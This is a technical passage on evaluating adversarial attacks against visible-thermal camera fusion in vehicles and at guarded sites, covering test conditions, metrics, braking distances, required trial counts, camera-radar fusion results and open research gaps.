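A test plan should first state what the attacker can reach. A passer-by can wear a pattern or leave a warm object at the roadside. An attacker who owns the same model of camera can also practise on it. Someone with access to the cable or the receiving computer can edit the images, and someone who controls the camera over the network can replace them. An attack that a passer-by carries out with 30% success may be a bigger risk than one that always works but requires access to the vehicle's internal network.

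An evaluation should also specify the attacker's goal, because that determines what counts as success. Attackers may want to hide themselves, hide another person, make the system detect an obstacle that isn't there, disable a camera or make the software mistake one person for another. A shirt that hides its wearer and a heat source that hides a pedestrian both cause missed detections, but the pedestrian has done nothing unusual and cannot avoid the risk.

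The following plan covers each stage between the scene and the response.

| Stage | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The same people in ordinary, random-pattern and optimized clothing | Misses by each camera's detector, and by both at once |
| Lens and internal processing | A hot object enters the view, stays and leaves | Missed and false people, including after the object has gone |
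| Registration | One video stream arrives late, or one object shifts | Misses at each size of shift |
| Fusion | One image is blank, damaged or false while the other is intact | The fused result beside each single-camera result |
| Decision | A complete drive or crossing | When the car brakes or the alarm sounds |
| Firmware and network | Old firmware, and a replay of matching recordings | Whether the operator receives a warning |

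### Six camera conditions

Each test of the fused system needs six conditions: both cameras intact, only the visible camera attacked, only the thermal camera attacked, both attacked, and each camera disconnected in turn. Attacking one camera shows whether the other can compensate. Disconnecting the same camera gives a baseline for comparison with the attack, because false data can do more harm than no data.

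A useful measure for hiding attacks is how many of the intact camera's detections survive fusion:

$$R = \frac{N_{both}}{N_{intact}}$$

$N_{intact}$ is the number of people a detector finds using only the intact camera, and $N_{both}$ is how many of those people the full system also reports. Suppose someone attacks the thermal camera in 200 crossings. The visible detector finds the person in 160 of them, and the fused system reports 120 of those 160. Then $R$ is 120/160, or 75%, and fusion has discarded a quarter of the correct detections. An ordinary success rate would mix these losses with the 40 people the visible detector missed.

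The tests should cover day, night, rain and fog, because each changes how much the camera that isn't under attack can contribute. If an attack targets the thermal camera, the visible camera still provides a good image by day but may show almost nothing on an unlit road at night. Thermal patterns should also be tested in warm and cold surroundings and under clear and cloudy skies, since reflected heat can weaken or reverse the patterns' contrast.

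Testing every combination on the complete system quickly becomes impractical. Six camera conditions, four kinds of light and weather, and two harms make 48 combinations. At 100 runs each, a single attack needs 4,800 runs, or 240 hours at the pace of the traffic-sign tests. A tester can first try all 48 on recorded image pairs, then repeat the worst ones on the complete system. The tester should also run some randomly chosen combinations on the complete system, because the ranking on research images may be wrong for the product, as it was for the traffic signs.

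### Controls, transfer and defences

Tests with ordinary clothing measure how often the system misses people when there is no attack, and a tester needs this rate to correct the attack's success rate. Tests with a random pattern of the same size and material show how much of the remaining effect comes from optimizing the pattern. For attacks that use heat sources, the equivalent controls are a test with no source and a test with a warm object of similar size placed without regard to the camera.

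Light and temperature change during a long outdoor test. Wang and colleagues stopped at three runs per combination partly for this reason, since 30 runs each would have taken at least ten hours per car. Mixing attacked and clean runs in random order would remove much of this problem, because the changes would affect both groups about equally.

A transfer test should use patterns optimized against several detectors other than the product's own, including an ensemble. The maker should then run a white-box test, with full knowledge of the product. The transfer result indicates the current risk from an attacker who doesn't know the product's internals, while the white-box result shows how far the risk could rise if the software leaks or someone copies it.

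Testers should above all try an adaptive attack on the defence, with as much computing time as the original attack had. They should choose the defence's settings using one set of images and measure its performance on another. They should also report the number of false warnings per hour of normal use, because users will switch off a defence that stops the car every few minutes.

### Time to brake, time to raise the alarm

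Whether a car hits someone can depend on how long the detector's misses last without a break. Suppose a car travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{11.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 8.8 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If it could first detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, it has about 21 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to spare, ignoring processing delays. An attack that hides the pedestrian in every second frame might do no harm. One that hides him for 2.5 seconds without a break leaves 2.2 metres for braking, and the car hits him at about 35 km/h.

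The test should record the longest gap in detection, when braking begins and the speed at impact. The dummy needs a realistic heat pattern, which NHTSA's braking tests do not require. If the system detects an object that isn't there, the test should record how hard and for how long the car brakes.

At a guarded site, the main measure is the share of intruders who reach the protected area before any alarm. The test should include the operator, who may dismiss an alarm if only one of the two images shows a person. It should also run for several nights to count false alarms.

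### How many trials are enough?

A test without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, for the true failure rate:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well for 30 trials or more.

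| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a system detects the person in all 100 crossings, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. A car with that rate would miss about 30 of every 1,000 pedestrians it met under the same conditions. One miss in the 100 crossings would raise the upper limit to 4.7%.

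The same calculation applies to attacks that never succeed. In the traffic-sign study, three failed runs with one patch are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. The formula above works even when every run has the same result, although Wang and colleagues write that they cannot calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the three results never varied. They also argue that more runs would probably give the same result, since the car has several chances to recognize the sign in each run. That is plausible, but three runs cannot confirm it. The evidence from all 28 failed combinations that such attacks rarely transfer is much stronger than the evidence from any one of them that a particular car is safe.

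Detecting a small difference between two conditions takes more trials than detecting a large one. To distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 independent trials in each condition. About 20 per condition are enough to distinguish 10% from 60%. A test with few trials can therefore reveal a powerful attack, but it cannot show that a defence has brought the miss rate back to normal.

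All these figures assume independent trials, and frames from one video are not independent. A standard correction for $n$ frames, with $m$ frames per video, is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{eff}$ is the equivalent number of independent frames and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames of the same video, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical results).

Zhu and colleagues took 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos, 45 from each. They do not report how strongly results from the same video are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the pairs would be worth about 227 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 73.5% success rate against early fusion would grow from about 1.2 percentage points to 5.7. Both margins assume that every pair showed the adversarial outfit, and they would be wider if fewer did. Taking twice as many frames from the same videos would only raise the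 sample from the equivalent of 227 independent pairs to 229.

The correction still does not account for having only five participants, and new volunteers would add more information than new frames. For a product test, the best unit is one complete drive or crossing, and the runs should cover many people, places and days.

### Would radar or lidar catch the error?

Carmakers can reply that a vehicle's other sensors can correct a mistake by its cameras. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this argument on five networks that combine colour cameras with radar. They simulated eight kinds of image damage, mostly blur, and three kinds of radar damage, but never both at once.

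Two of the networks, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. The table gives mAP for the two detectors.

| Condition | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camera tests: no attack | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Medium vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.361 |
| Strong vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Radar tests: no attack | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
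| False radar points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 0.372 | 0.537 |

The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so results can be compared fairly only within each group. Strong blur lowered both detectors' scores by about 25%, while removing most of the radar points lowered them by less than 3%. Distance estimates degraded more, and even the mildest vertical blur more than tripled one network's average error.

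The 25% figure may understate the damage. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, but their dataset, nuScenes, has six cameras around the car. Under most kinds of strong blur, both detectors' scores levelled off at almost the same values. If the scores cover all six views, the detectors may have missed nearly every object in front of the car while detecting the others as before.

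Radar helped so little because these detectors commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the image, it may also discard the pedestrian's radar echo. Zhou and colleagues describe the detectors as robust to radar attacks, but the same results are also evidence that the detectors hardly depend on radar, which makes it a poor backup.

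The study is a limited test of the carmakers' reply. Blurring a whole image resembles a dirty lens more than a patch on one person, and the tests did not include lidar, a thermal camera, or a radar that could trigger the brakes by itself. The results are good evidence against assuming that adding another fused sensor protects the system, but they do not rule out that an independent sensor would help.

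Adding an independent sensor could help considerably. Suppose a car has separate visible, thermal and radar detectors and acts when any two agree. Each detector misses 10% of people and reports a phantom in 5% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If an attack hides a person from one sensor, the other two must both detect them, so the car misses 19% of people. If an attack makes one sensor report a phantom, the car accepts it when at least one of the others also reports it by mistake, which happens 9.75% of the time. With only the two cameras, hiding a person from one camera always works if the car requires both to agree, and creating a phantom in one always works if the car acts on either.

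The protection is weakest at night. If the visible detector misses 60% of people on a dark road and an attack defeats the thermal one, visible and radar both detect a person only 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so the system misses 64%.

Lidar and radar have weaknesses too. Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite attacks that remove real objects from lidar data and others that exploit radar's signal processing. They also cite a 2021 study of objects designed to be invisible to both camera and lidar. If a system relies on a third sensor as a defence, the evaluation should therefore include attacks on that sensor, both alone and combined with attacks on each camera.

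Zhou and colleagues add three recommendations for testing such defences. Testers should include moderate attacks, because medium blur was often almost as harmful as strong blur. They should try kinds of damage that the system did not see in training. They should also check whether the system relies less on the damaged sensor and still uses the good one, instead of reporting only a final accuracy score.

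### Gaps in the research on thermal attacks

The survey by Aaryan and Zhou ends with six open problems. Most concern a different use of heat, in which software on a car's computer infers which programs are running from the chips' temperature, power use and clock speed. An entertainment app could do this without special permission if it shares a processor with the driving software.

In their own experiment on a workstation, a classifier used such readings to identify eight tasks with 95.8% accuracy. In a smaller test with four neural networks, the correct network was always among the classifier's top two guesses. With only 32 samples, the true top-two error rate could still be as high as 9%, even if the samples were independent. When another program used the graphics processor at the same time, the classifier's F1 score on the four networks fell from 0.958 to 0.582.

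Nobody has measured whether temperature readings reveal which neural network is running on the computers and software in real vehicles. An intruder who learned which network a car uses could attack its cameras with a pattern optimized against that network. Other open questions are whether a sensor on one chip can reveal the activity of another in the same package, and how to give ordinary apps coarser temperature readings while the cooling system keeps exact ones. Aaryan and Zhou also ask whether deliberately running other tasks could hide the signal without slowing the driving software.

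The fifth gap is the lack of ready-made templates for including these risks in a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434.

The remaining gap, and the most important one for visible-thermal systems, is how far a car should rely on a thermal detection that the visible camera cannot confirm. If the car always acts on such detections, it will brake for heat decoys, but requiring confirmation would make it miss real people in the dark. Aaryan and Zhou point out that a person not appearing in the visible image at night is not in itself a sign of an attack.

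Recommended measures include weighting each sensor by its current reliability and testing how the driving software responds to heaters, bulb boards, and heated or cooled clothing. The test should count the false objects the car accepts and the real hazards it misses while its other sensors are unreliable. Otherwise, a defence could score perfectly against false pedestrians by ignoring everyone only the thermal camera detects.

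Only three of the thirteen works in the survey attack thermal cameras, and none presents a pattern designed for both visible and thermal cameras. The test plan therefore needs to include the dual-camera patches and clothing as well.
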